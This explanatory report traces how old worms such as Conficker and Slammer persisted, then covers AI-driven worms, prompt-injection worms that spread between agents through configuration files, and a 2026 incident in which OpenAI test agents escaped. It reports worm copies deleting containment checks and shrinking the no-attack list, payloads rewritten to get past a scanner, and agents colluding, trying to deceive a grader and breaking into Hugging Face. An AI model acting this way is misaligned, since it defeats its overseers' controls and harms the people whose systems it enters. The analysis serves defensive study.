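Countries differed far more in their peak infection rates, which ranged from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to over 1 percent. These are hourly counts, so the true shares were higher. Some of the difference arose because vulnerable versions of Windows were more common in some countries than in others. After allowing for that, a country's general level of computing development and its rate of unlicensed software accounted for 78 percent of the remaining variation. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with low rates, other things being equal. People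 with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft would disable their software. That probably explains part of the link, although the study shows only a correlation.

### What national campaigns achieved

Several governments and industry bodies had set up programmes to clean infected home computers. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers, notified them through their Internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared seven countries that had such programmes with the rest and found no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. A difference in the rate of decline as large as the one they saw would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54).

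With only seven countries in one group, the test could easily miss a modest benefit. Staff at the German programme also said much of their country's work against Conficker came before the programme opened. Still, the result is evidence against a large effect, and most infected machines in these countries were on the home networks the programmes were meant to reach.

The one sign of success came from the Netherlands, where the two largest providers ran their own schemes. The share of Dutch infections that were on home networks fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013, as home users cleaned up faster than other users in the country.

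Elsewhere, providers may have ignored the reports because the worm's creators no longer controlled it. Two North American providers told the researchers they had warned customers. Some customers ignored repeated warnings, and others cleaned their machines but were soon reinfected. Licensing rules also kept the providers from handing out a removal tool, so they had to send people to various websites.

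In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. Ordinary replacement of old computers alone should have removed the worm faster, so people with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them.

### Which networks were infected

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) recorded 24.9 million infected addresses in the first eight days of January 2010. Asghari and colleagues fault the study for not correcting for changing addresses, and its total is about four times the daily counts from around that time. The breakdown of that total is more useful, although changing addresses distort it too.

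China had 34 percent of the addresses, Brazil 9 percent and Russia 7 percent. North America had only 1.1 percent, whereas more than 40 percent of the machines infected by Code Red and Slammer were in the United States. The ranking is different when counting network operators with infected customers. Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* reports that Russia had the most, with 1,075, and the United States was second with 604.

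About 99 percent of the infected addresses had connections slower than 1 megabit a second, which suggests home users. The researchers also found 714 addresses in government or military networks and 2,847 at Fortune 100 companies.

Networks infected with Conficker tended to be close together. Shin and colleagues grouped neighbouring networks within about 100 kilometres of each other, and in 73 percent of the groups, all the networks had similar numbers of infections. They concluded that Conficker mostly spread to nearby machines. The worm did search nearby addresses, but neighbouring networks often belong to the same provider, so they may have had similar numbers of infections because they had similar customers.

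Existing blacklists contained only 17 percent of the infected addresses. Most blacklists are built from spam reports, so an infected machine that sends no spam can easily stay off them.

### A half-life for Conficker

Two dated counts are enough for a rough estimate of how fast Conficker declined worldwide. On 28 October 2009 the Working Group counted about 7 million addresses. By September 2014, when Asghari's records end, nearly a million machines remained. That is a fall by a factor of seven in 59 months:

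half-life = 59 × ln 2 / ln 7 ≈ 21 months

At that rate, about 670,000 would have remained a year later. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*, written nearly seven years after the worm appeared, reports over 700,000 addresses.

The agreement is good, but the test is easy to pass because the third count comes only a year after the second. Any half-life from 16 months to three years would have predicted a third count between 590,000 and 790,000. The first count also dates from before the peak. If the number had stayed at 7 million until the end of 2010, the half-life after that would have been 16 months.

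Figures from Hong Kong cover a longer period and show a slower decline. HKCERT, the city's computer emergency team, recorded 565 addresses with Conficker in the first quarter of 2019. Five years later, HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* listed 203. A half-life of 21 months would have left only 78. The actual half-life was about 41 months, and the number rose by 13 percent in the last quarter of that period.

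One city's figures can't settle the matter, but there is reason to expect a slower decline. An exponential curve would fit if every infected machine had the same chance of leaving the total in a given month, but the machines that somebody looks after go first, so those that remain are increasingly neglected. About 9,000 addresses are left worldwide in 2026 if the total has halved every 21 months since 2015, or about 75,000 if it has halved every 41 months.

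### What the latest counts measure

| Worm | Period | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | January–March 2024 | 203 | Hong Kong addresses trying to contact the worm's controllers, on the busiest day |
| WannaCry | April–June 2026 | about 5,100 | Kaspersky customers whose software detected it |
| Slammer | Early 2023 | 0 | Copies that reached about 300 test systems in a few weeks |

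Only the Conficker figure comes close to a count of infected machines, and it covers a single city. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports Trend Micro's count of 2.5 million "successful infections" in 2017, over three times the number of addresses seen two years earlier. Trend Micro sells antivirus software, so it probably added up a year of detections, including repeated ones on the same machines.

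The WannaCry figure comes from Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. The company's products protected 71,860 people from ransomware in those three months, and 7.14 percent of them had encountered WannaCry, more than any other named family. Kaspersky counted people whose software had caught the worm, so the number of infected machines could be much higher or lower. Blocked attempts are an even worse guide to that number, since the attempts Symantec blocked in 2017 averaged about 73 per computer.

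WannaCry's share was 8.19 percent in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2025. Non-mobile statistics*. The drop may not mean fewer infections, because the share also depends on how active other ransomware was.

Slammer appears to be extinct on the public Internet. In March 2011 Kaspersky saw the worm's traffic fall sharply within days and could not confirm why, though one theory was that a large provider had begun to filter its port. Sophos still reported activity in 2012. In late 2016 the security company Check Point reported a surge of attempts against 172 countries, according to Security Affairs. But anyone can send Slammer's single packet, so the surge doesn't prove that many machines were infected.

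*Remembering SQL Slammer*, by Kristoff, describes a more direct test. For several weeks around the worm's twentieth anniversary, he monitored about 300 systems across the Internet and received no copies of it. One infected machine sending 4,000 scans a second would have reached one of those systems about once an hour, so even one active copy should have shown up, unless a filter blocked it or its faulty random-number generator missed all 300 addresses. Infected machines could still exist on private networks.

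In February 2026, a member of the North American network operators' mailing list claimed that Slammer and Conficker were still scanning. John (2026), apparently Kristoff, replied that he had found no trace of Slammer and would like to see evidence. He also doubted that anyone still ran the Conficker sinkholes, because most registrars had long ago stopped redirecting the worm's domain names. If he is right, a worldwide count of Conficker infections may no longer be possible.

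### What an old infection can still do

A machine infected with Conficker stays exposed to other attackers because the worm turns off Windows updates and security software. In late 2014 Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker sinkhole records with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program. Over six weeks, 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 percent when they compared the records day by day, which reduces the effect of machines changing addresses.

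Old infections also waste bandwidth and the time of staff who repeatedly clean the same network. The response has lasting drawbacks too. Kristoff found that a university was still blocking legitimate traffic on Slammer's port 20 years later, although such filters had also stopped some newer attacks there.

None of this lets the worm begin a new campaign. Without new instructions, an abandoned copy can only repeat the methods in its code, against a shrinking number of machines still vulnerable to them. Shin and colleagues estimated that in 2010 Conficker's machines could together have sent between 160 gigabits and 2 terabits of traffic a second, enough to overwhelm a popular website. Nobody could order such an attack without a way to reach the machines.

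That protection is weaker for some infections than for others. The original WannaCry still has a working payload and stays harmless only while its domain responds. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* says that hundreds of thousands of PCs may still have the worm. Conficker's update channel could also reopen if the registries have stopped blocking its domain names, and anyone who still has the original signing key could then send new code to the infected machines.

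## Worms driven by language models with frozen weights

A worm built around a language model with frozen weights can use a method next week that is absent from those weights and unknown to the worm's creators this week. The weights are as fixed as Conficker's code, but the model's behaviour also depends on its recent input.

### Fixed weights, changing context

A language model takes in a stretch of text, its *context*, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. An ordinary program around the model, the *harness*, picks a continuation, carries out any command in it, and adds the result to the context. Write w for the weights, c for the context, a for the action and o for the result. One step of an attack is then

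a(t) is drawn from p_w(a | c(t))

c(t+1) = trim(c(t) + a(t) + o(t))

The weights w are the same at every step, but the context changes. It may include a description of the target, an error message, a stolen password or a newly published security advisory, each of which changes what the model is likely to try next. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

The "trim" in the second line is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an attack outgrows that limit, the harness has to shorten it or drop the oldest parts, and whatever it drops no longer affects the model. If the whole record is lost, the model is as likely to make the same mistakes as it was at the start.

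Guan and colleagues report that small models lost track of passwords before they needed them and retried exploits that had already failed. The Morris worm also repeated attacks that could not work. Guan and colleagues addressed both problems mainly in the harness. One call to the model proposed a plan, and another compared the plan with the commands already tried and removed anything that had failed. After several failures in a row, the harness made the model consider a different flaw. It also kept confirmed facts in a separate list, so a password found early was still available dozens of steps later. The worm's ability to learn from failure therefore depended partly on fixed code that people had written beforehand.

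Even so, nobody could have listed all of this worm's methods before release, because the list would have had to cover every text the worm might later read, including advisories not yet written.

### Fifteen runs on an isolated network

Guan and colleagues published their results in June 2026. They used one open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download, and did not retrain it. The model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The targets were 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, a printer and a camera. The researchers gave each at least one flaw, such as an old software bug, a default password or a badly configured service. Every run started with one copy of the worm, which had no information about the network, and lasted seven days without human help.

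| Stage | Machines per run, on average | Share of the 33 | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% | 82% |
| Gained elevated access | 23.1 | 70% | 44% |
| Started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% of machines already taken over |

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of flaws identified. The share of all 33 machines was 70 percent. The 44 percent success rate is an average that gives each machine equal weight. Across all machines, the worm succeeded in 337 of 996 attempts, or 34 percent. This rate is lower because the worm tried the hard machines more often.

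In two thirds of the failed exploits, the model had chosen a suitable technique but got the commands wrong. The worm compromised one web application in all 15 attempts. It succeeded only once in 54 attempts on a machine with the flaw that attackers used against the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and 8 times in 30 on the machine with the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited.

The worm needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Infections also grew roughly linearly at first, whereas Slammer's grew exponentially. In the growth equation, every infected machine adds scanning power. Here, all the copies shared a pool of processors that could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, so a new copy added no capacity for reasoning, which probably explains the linear growth. A worm that captured its own processors might speed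 up as it spread, although Guan and colleagues note that one starting from a single processor could be slower than theirs.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. It succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. It succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on one Linux kernel flaw and 13 of 23 on another, both of which let an ordinary user take over a machine.

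This is the experiment's best evidence that a worm can gain methods while its weights stay the same. Guan and colleagues only had to supply a document to give their worm a new way in, whereas Conficker's developers had to write and deliver new code.

However, the document provided much of what the worm needed. For the two Linux flaws, it contained exploit instructions that were already public, so the worm only had to apply a known method to a particular machine. The paper reports no runs without the documents, so it does not show how much they helped. The Marimo flaw let anyone open a command terminal without a password, and a good attacker might have found it without help. Real attackers were using it within ten hours of its disclosure.

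The researchers also supplied the documents, because the network had no Internet connection. Outside a laboratory, either the worm would have to find new advisories or someone would have to send them. Sending them would create a kind of update channel, which defenders could try to block. If they succeeded, the worm could still adapt to each machine it encountered, but it would no longer receive information about new flaws.

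### What the copies shared

Each copy of the worm reserved a target before attacking it, so that two copies would not attack the same machine. A new copy received a list of the remaining targets. When one copy found a password, all the others could use it.

Several copies attacked the difficult machines one after another, each with a fresh line of reasoning. Their success is weak evidence of learning, because repetition alone makes success much more likely. If each attempt has a one in three chance of succeeding, at least one of six independent attempts will succeed 91 percent of the time. A success rate that rose from the first attempt to the sixth would be better evidence, but Guan and colleagues report only the totals for each machine.

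Knowledge shared among a worm's copies can survive in a single copy, as one accident showed. The researchers mistakenly packaged a file of administrators' passwords with the worm in one run, which they left out of their results. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one, which they had overlooked. That copy still had the passwords, shared them with its new copies and spread through the network a second time. The passwords survived in that copy's record, not in the model's weights, and defenders could have made the record useless by changing the passwords.

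Some copies also changed the harness. It contained a list of addresses that the worm was not supposed to attack, and copies removed machines from the list before targeting them. It also contained a check that kept the worm from running outside a virtual machine. On some systems the check failed by mistake, so new copies did not start. In several cases the copy that had launched them read the error message, found the check and deleted it without being instructed to.

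A kill switch like WannaCry's would therefore be much less dependable in such a worm. Guan and colleagues had expected this and enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it, and the worm did not escape.

### What the runs did not test

No defender opposed the worm during the main runs, and the target machines kept logs but had no antivirus software, intrusion response or active firewall. The researchers stopped copies in the excluded run, and in two others they removed mechanisms that copies had set up to restart themselves. They did not change the defences to test whether the worm could get past the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that the worm could adapt to different machines, but not that it could adapt to an opponent who was studying it, as Conficker's authors adapted to theirs.

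The network was also unusually easy to attack, because every machine had a flaw the worm might exploit and could reach every other machine. On a real network, the worm would have to find a few vulnerable machines among many that it could not exploit.

The researchers gave the worm tools for opening remote sessions, moving files and installing copies, along with a library of guidance that the harness consulted in relevant situations. Before they built the copying tools, the model kept making errors when it tried to install itself. The 88 percent success rate for copying therefore measures the model and the tools combined.

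Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could run its model on captured processors, giving it administrators' passwords for five suitable machines. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm set up a working model and a copy of itself that used it. In 30, it at least started a copy that depended on a model elsewhere. In the main runs, every copy depended on the researchers' processors and sent its requests to the first machine through the copies it descended from. Disconnecting the first machine would apparently have cut every copy off from the model in those runs, so Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm has no single point of failure describes only its design.

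### Criticism and replies

The worm did not conceal its activity. It contacted its copies through unusual ports and reused passwords in regular patterns, which monitoring software could detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out concealment to limit misuse, and that a criminal could use the same reasoning to evade detection. That is plausible, but nobody has tested how much slower or less reliable the worm would become if it also had to evade detection.

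People also disagree about patching, though their positions are compatible. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that some experts see no reason to panic. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists patching among the measures that still block the worm, along with dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told AFP that defenders now have to anticipate every flaw a device might have (The Standard, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*). A single patch could completely protect a machine against a worm like Slammer, but it may not be enough against this one. Still, the worm cannot enter a machine that has no weakness it can use, and Guan and colleagues themselves say that even basic division of the network would greatly limit its reach.

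*Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) calls the worm "a confirmation" rather than a breakthrough. This is partly fair, because other researchers had already shown AI agents breaking into networks and copying themselves in separate experiments. Guan and colleagues' contribution was to combine the two. The headline of *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) adds that the worm "learns as it spreads", which is true only if learning includes keeping notes, since the model itself does not improve.

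Outsiders cannot easily check the results because Guan and colleagues have withheld the code and the model's name. They are still arranging a way for vetted researchers to request access.

### Copying the model itself

Earlier experiments tested a narrower form of self-replication. In 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Guan and colleagues group it with tests of whether an AI agent can obtain computing power, copy its code or weights, and start a new instance. The agent does not have to break into a series of machines, so passing one of these tests does not show that it could spread as a worm.

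Anthropic examined a similar question for cheap household devices in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight simulated Android devices, each with a control port the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. It spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

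Models small enough to fit on such devices therefore cannot yet do the job. Such devices also run models slowly. Anthropic ran a medium-sized model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that rate, a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target.

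### Worms made of text

A worm can also spread between AI agents without breaking into the machines they run on. The worm is a message that an agent mistakes for instructions and copies to other agents. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a message that spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that had stored the message could retrieve it while writing another email and pass it on.

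*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents with access to their files and chat channels. The worm was a message that caused an agent to copy the message into the agent's own configuration file. The agent read that file at the start of every session, so it followed the instructions each time and passed them on to other agents. The paper counted a trial as a success only if the message stayed in the file, its harmful command ran and the agent sent the message on.

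The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, which covered five models, three ways of delivering the message and three harmful commands. An add-on package that agents installed worked in 82 percent of trials, direct messages in 55 percent and links to a web page in 51 percent.

If a target refused, the infected agent could try up to two more times. Zhang and colleagues say that repeated attempts wear down a model's safeguards. The next table compares their results with the success rate expected from three independent attempts, each as likely to succeed as the first.

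| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Every model resisted better than the last column predicts, probably because each one consistently refused some versions of the attack and often accepted others. Later attempts may still have benefited from what the agent had read in earlier ones, but there is no sign of this in the figures, and repetition can account for all the gains.

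The message and the model carrying it can change separately. Every agent passed on the same file when a link or package delivered the message, but when agents had to rewrite the message, it gradually lost force. For example, an order from a "coordinator" might become a suggestion from a colleague. In tests of up to five steps, rewritten messages travelled an average of 3.0 steps, compared with 4.8 for packages. The agents could adapt what they said to a hesitant target, but the worm still deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the sender compare the recipient's copy with the original word by word.

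Frozen weights help explain why these agents are vulnerable. Because a model keeps nothing between sessions, its harness saves notes and instructions in files, and the worm only has to get into one of them. In all 90 tests, the message was still there after five restarts.

At best, written warnings in the same files cut the success rate on four of the models from 65 percent to 37 percent. Blocking the agents' commands stopped the harmful payloads, but the agent still passed the message on in about 70 percent of trials. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because nothing it wrote reached the real configuration file. Zhang and colleagues found 50 users' backups and active configurations on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on.

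Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes, another agent program, which has a scanner for malicious packages. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers then rewrote the payloads to get past it, and the new versions succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials. As with Conficker, the worm's human authors made the changes.

Their forecast for a real outbreak is much less certain. It assumes that the laboratory success rate holds among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per round. With the most compliant model, the worm reaches almost all of them in about five rounds according to one passage, and in seven or eight according to another. The longer estimate fits their own growth rate better, since at that rate one infected agent would lead to only about 3,800 after five rounds. Human users might also notice the messages, and busy channels would make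 them less prominent.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three unnamed agent programs. A single message spread through three agents in each program, and between programs, without anyone adapting it along the way. Before releasing the message, they had used language models to find wording that would survive when agents summarised or paraphrased it, so the adaptation was again the authors' work.

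Zha and Wang report that the attack worked 100 percent of the time with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not give the number of trials in their evaluation. They infer that the weakness lies in the design of agent programs more than in any model. Two older models are weak evidence for that, and Zhang and colleagues found success rates from 40 to 84 percent depending on the model. The design also matters, since the sandbox stopped the worm whichever model was running.

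Their proposed defence tracks which files contain material from untrusted sources. It stops an agent from rereading such a file while the agent can still send messages or change other files. In tests on one of the three programs, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also offer a proof that no worm can persist under these rules, but it assumes that the software labels all untrusted material correctly and checks every attempt to read it.

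### Outside the laboratory

Guan and colleagues say their prototype has never run outside its isolated network. In mid-October 2026, AFP still described AI-driven worms as a future danger. Its report, published by ETV Bharat as *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), says Anthropic thought small models might be only months away from spreading between devices by themselves. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. He thought people using AI to improve their own attacks were a bigger threat at present.

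AI agents had already carried out real intrusions by then. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its Claude Code system did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six points in each operation. In July 2026, AI programs running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. As described, neither incident involved a program that copied itself from one victim to the next. Papernot also stressed that a person had to launch the first copy of his team's worm, although it could then copy itself without help.

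## What the record implies for AI agents that do not learn after release

Defenders beat worms largely because they could study fixed code and change their own behaviour. The same advantage suggests a reassuring argument about AI agents with frozen weights:

1. A long campaign against people, such as an attempt to seize a country's computer systems and keep control of them, will meet countermeasures that its planner did not foresee.
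2. An agent that cannot learn will go on using methods that people have already beaten.
3. People do learn, so they will keep finding countermeasures.
4. The campaign will therefore fail.

Suppose that the agent has to survive k new countermeasures in a row, and that it survives each with probability s. Its chance of lasting through the whole campaign is

s^k

If s, the agent's chance of surviving each countermeasure, is 90 percent, its chance of surviving 20 of them is only 12 percent. If s is 99 percent, that chance is 82 percent. The argument therefore holds only if the campaign is long enough for the agent to face many countermeasures, and each has a fair chance of stopping the model.

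Time can also work against the defenders. If the agent needs only one opening, and defenders have a 1 percent chance of leaving one each day, the chance of at least one opening within a year is 97 percent. For years, Conficker's copies could have used an unblocked domain name on any day without learning anything. A long campaign favours the defenders when the agent must keep something it could lose, or when it cannot use the kind of openings that appear.

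### Who argues this

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, or based it on computer worms. The closest debate is about *continual learning*, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills and knowledge during use. Two writers have argued that today's language models lack it, but neither concludes that this makes AI safe.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, is mainly concerned with ordinary work. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". In a summary reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, he says it is hard to get normal human-like labour out of these models, and doubts that today's systems would transform the economy if progress stopped. His argument has little bearing on attacks, because an intruder may need only a few days, whereas an employee may take months to become useful. In *Thoughts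 on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes himself as "explosively bullish" about the long term.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a language model cannot pick up continual learning by imitation. If somebody wrote a program that gathered data and repeatedly retrained the model on it, the learning would come from that program.

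But Byrnes expects the greatest danger from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that researchers could take such a system from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence with 30 person-years of work or less. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes his estimate of the risk of catastrophe as high. If he is right, any reassurance from the limits of language models would end once someone built this other kind of AI.

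Other writers doubt that frozen weights are much of a limit. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model's context and stored notes can replace changes to its weights for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating the weights may be closer than people assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that company heads also disagree, with Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence agreeing with Patel and Dario Amodei of Anthropic more optimistic.

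### The case against reassurance

People's ability to learn may not protect them from an AI agent with frozen weights, because people need time to respond. SQL Slammer reached nearly all its targets before operators filtered its traffic, and NotPetya ruined Maersk's network before the staff knew what was happening. Neither worm faced a new countermeasure in the minutes this took, so its inability to learn didn't hinder it.

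A language model also has far more to draw on than a conventional worm. The Morris worm, for example, had four ways into a machine. A model's training data describes a great many techniques, and the model can combine them with error messages, stolen passwords and new advisories, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Defenders who block one method may face another within an hour, even though the model's weights have not changed.

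A planner can also prepare to lose a method without knowing exactly how it will happen. Conficker's developers gave version C a second update route, which they needed a month later. A frozen model might make similar preparations at the start of a campaign. To stop it, defenders would need a countermeasure that it had not prepared for and could not work out how to answer at the time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

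In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. They were not worms, but they attacked real systems that people were defending. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both from August 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared service, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public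 model.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared service, rebuilds it and closes the flaw they used |
| 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 | Agents reach the Internet through another flaw |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
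| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had known an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI made the connection while investigating an alert about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

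The attack had largely died down before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. They later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

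Neither report states outright whether the models' weights stayed frozen during the attack. They probably did, because both reports discuss training separately and treat these runs as evaluations, which normally use a finished model. OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from METR's report.

METR's account depends on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI set the scope, supplied the records and could remove non-public information. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had lied. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. The basic dates are more certain than METR's reconstruction of the agents' reasons, because Hugging Face also reported that the access ended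 on 13 July.

### A brief strike or a long hold

The agents went from running their first command on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. By the time Hugging Face cut them off, they had copied private data and source code. Replacing the credentials stopped further access but could not retrieve the copies. Sabotage and theft can both succeed before defenders cut the attacker off, even if the attacker could not have kept its access for another week.

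Holding power for months is harder because defenders can study the attack and change the systems the attacker depends on. Conficker's opponents did this and cut its authors off from most infected machines, even though the authors could learn. An AI agent that needed continuing access to other people's computers would face the same problem.

Still, people counter a long campaign only if they notice it and decide to act. Agents left their first message on OpenAI's shared service on 12 May, and OpenAI took the service offline 54 days later. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, linked it to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to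 act on them.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing about the attack. The new system shows that people adapted afterwards, whereas the argument depends on their adapting while the campaign is still running.

People also need working equipment to respond. Maersk rebuilt its network with outside help and one surviving copy of its central records. An attack that disabled enough of a society's communications could prevent the later stages of the contest, so a brief first strike might decide a campaign that was expected to be long.

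Defenders can prepare before an attack begins. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers a scenario in which advanced AI attacks people with a biological weapon. He argues that early detection and other protective measures could stop the disease from spreading unnoticed, and that the scenario's rapid technical progress would also make those measures easier to deploy. Like a patch installed before a worm appears, these defences would work whether or not the attacker could learn, but only if somebody put them in place in time.

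### Countermeasures the model has not seen

Early July included one small test of whether a model can get past a new countermeasure. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July and blocked the route that agents had used to take control of it. Three early attempts to reach the outside world through the rebuilt service failed. Agents succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's records started. The rebuild had also erased their messages, but by that evening they had found another way to leave notes.

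A worm that depended on the old flaw could not have done this. But the countermeasure was weak, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. The defenders were repairing a damaged service, not trying to outwit the model. Some of the main model's training also took place while earlier agents were already using the service in this way, which may have helped it.

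The agents also adapted to one another's mistakes. On the morning of 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents were using cryptographic signatures to show who had written a message. At least 19 of them adopted the scheme that day, and a later group found the messages and adopted it too. This supports the claim in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that notes can partly substitute for learning, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

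Agents were less successful at recognising a deliberate response. When Hugging Face cut them off, some assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another correctly reported that its credential no longer worked. An attacker that mistakes a defence for a fault wastes time and doesn't change its plan, which is a serious weakness in a long contest. However, the evidence is limited, because METR's investigation covered events only up to that day and does not show whether these agents would have worked out what had happened.

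A proper test would put the same frozen model against people who repeatedly changed their defences, and measure its success rate in each round. Guan and colleagues did not do this, and the Hugging Face breach ended too soon to provide the data. The value of s in the calculation above is therefore unknown for any current model.

### One flaw in every copy

One filtering rule worked against every copy of Slammer. Copies of a language model have identical weights, so a countermeasure that works against one copy may also work against the rest.

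Let p be the chance that a countermeasure beats the model itself, and therefore every copy. If it doesn't, suppose that each of n copies independently gets past with probability q. The chance that at least one succeeds is

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − q)^n)

| Copies | No shared flaw (p = 0, q = 10%) | 30% chance of a shared flaw (p = 30%, q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 70% |
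| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70% |

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by running more copies, but extra copies soon stop helping if they all share a flaw. Zhang and colleagues' tests of messages that spread between agents fit this pattern, since repeated attempts against the same model succeeded less often than independent attempts would have.

The agents in July shared a mistaken belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. They had inferred this from a paper about the test, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had found a way to compute the required answers and could simply have submitted them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist, and METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Another agent could easily have corrected the mistake by testing the belief, but the available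 records contain no sign that one did.

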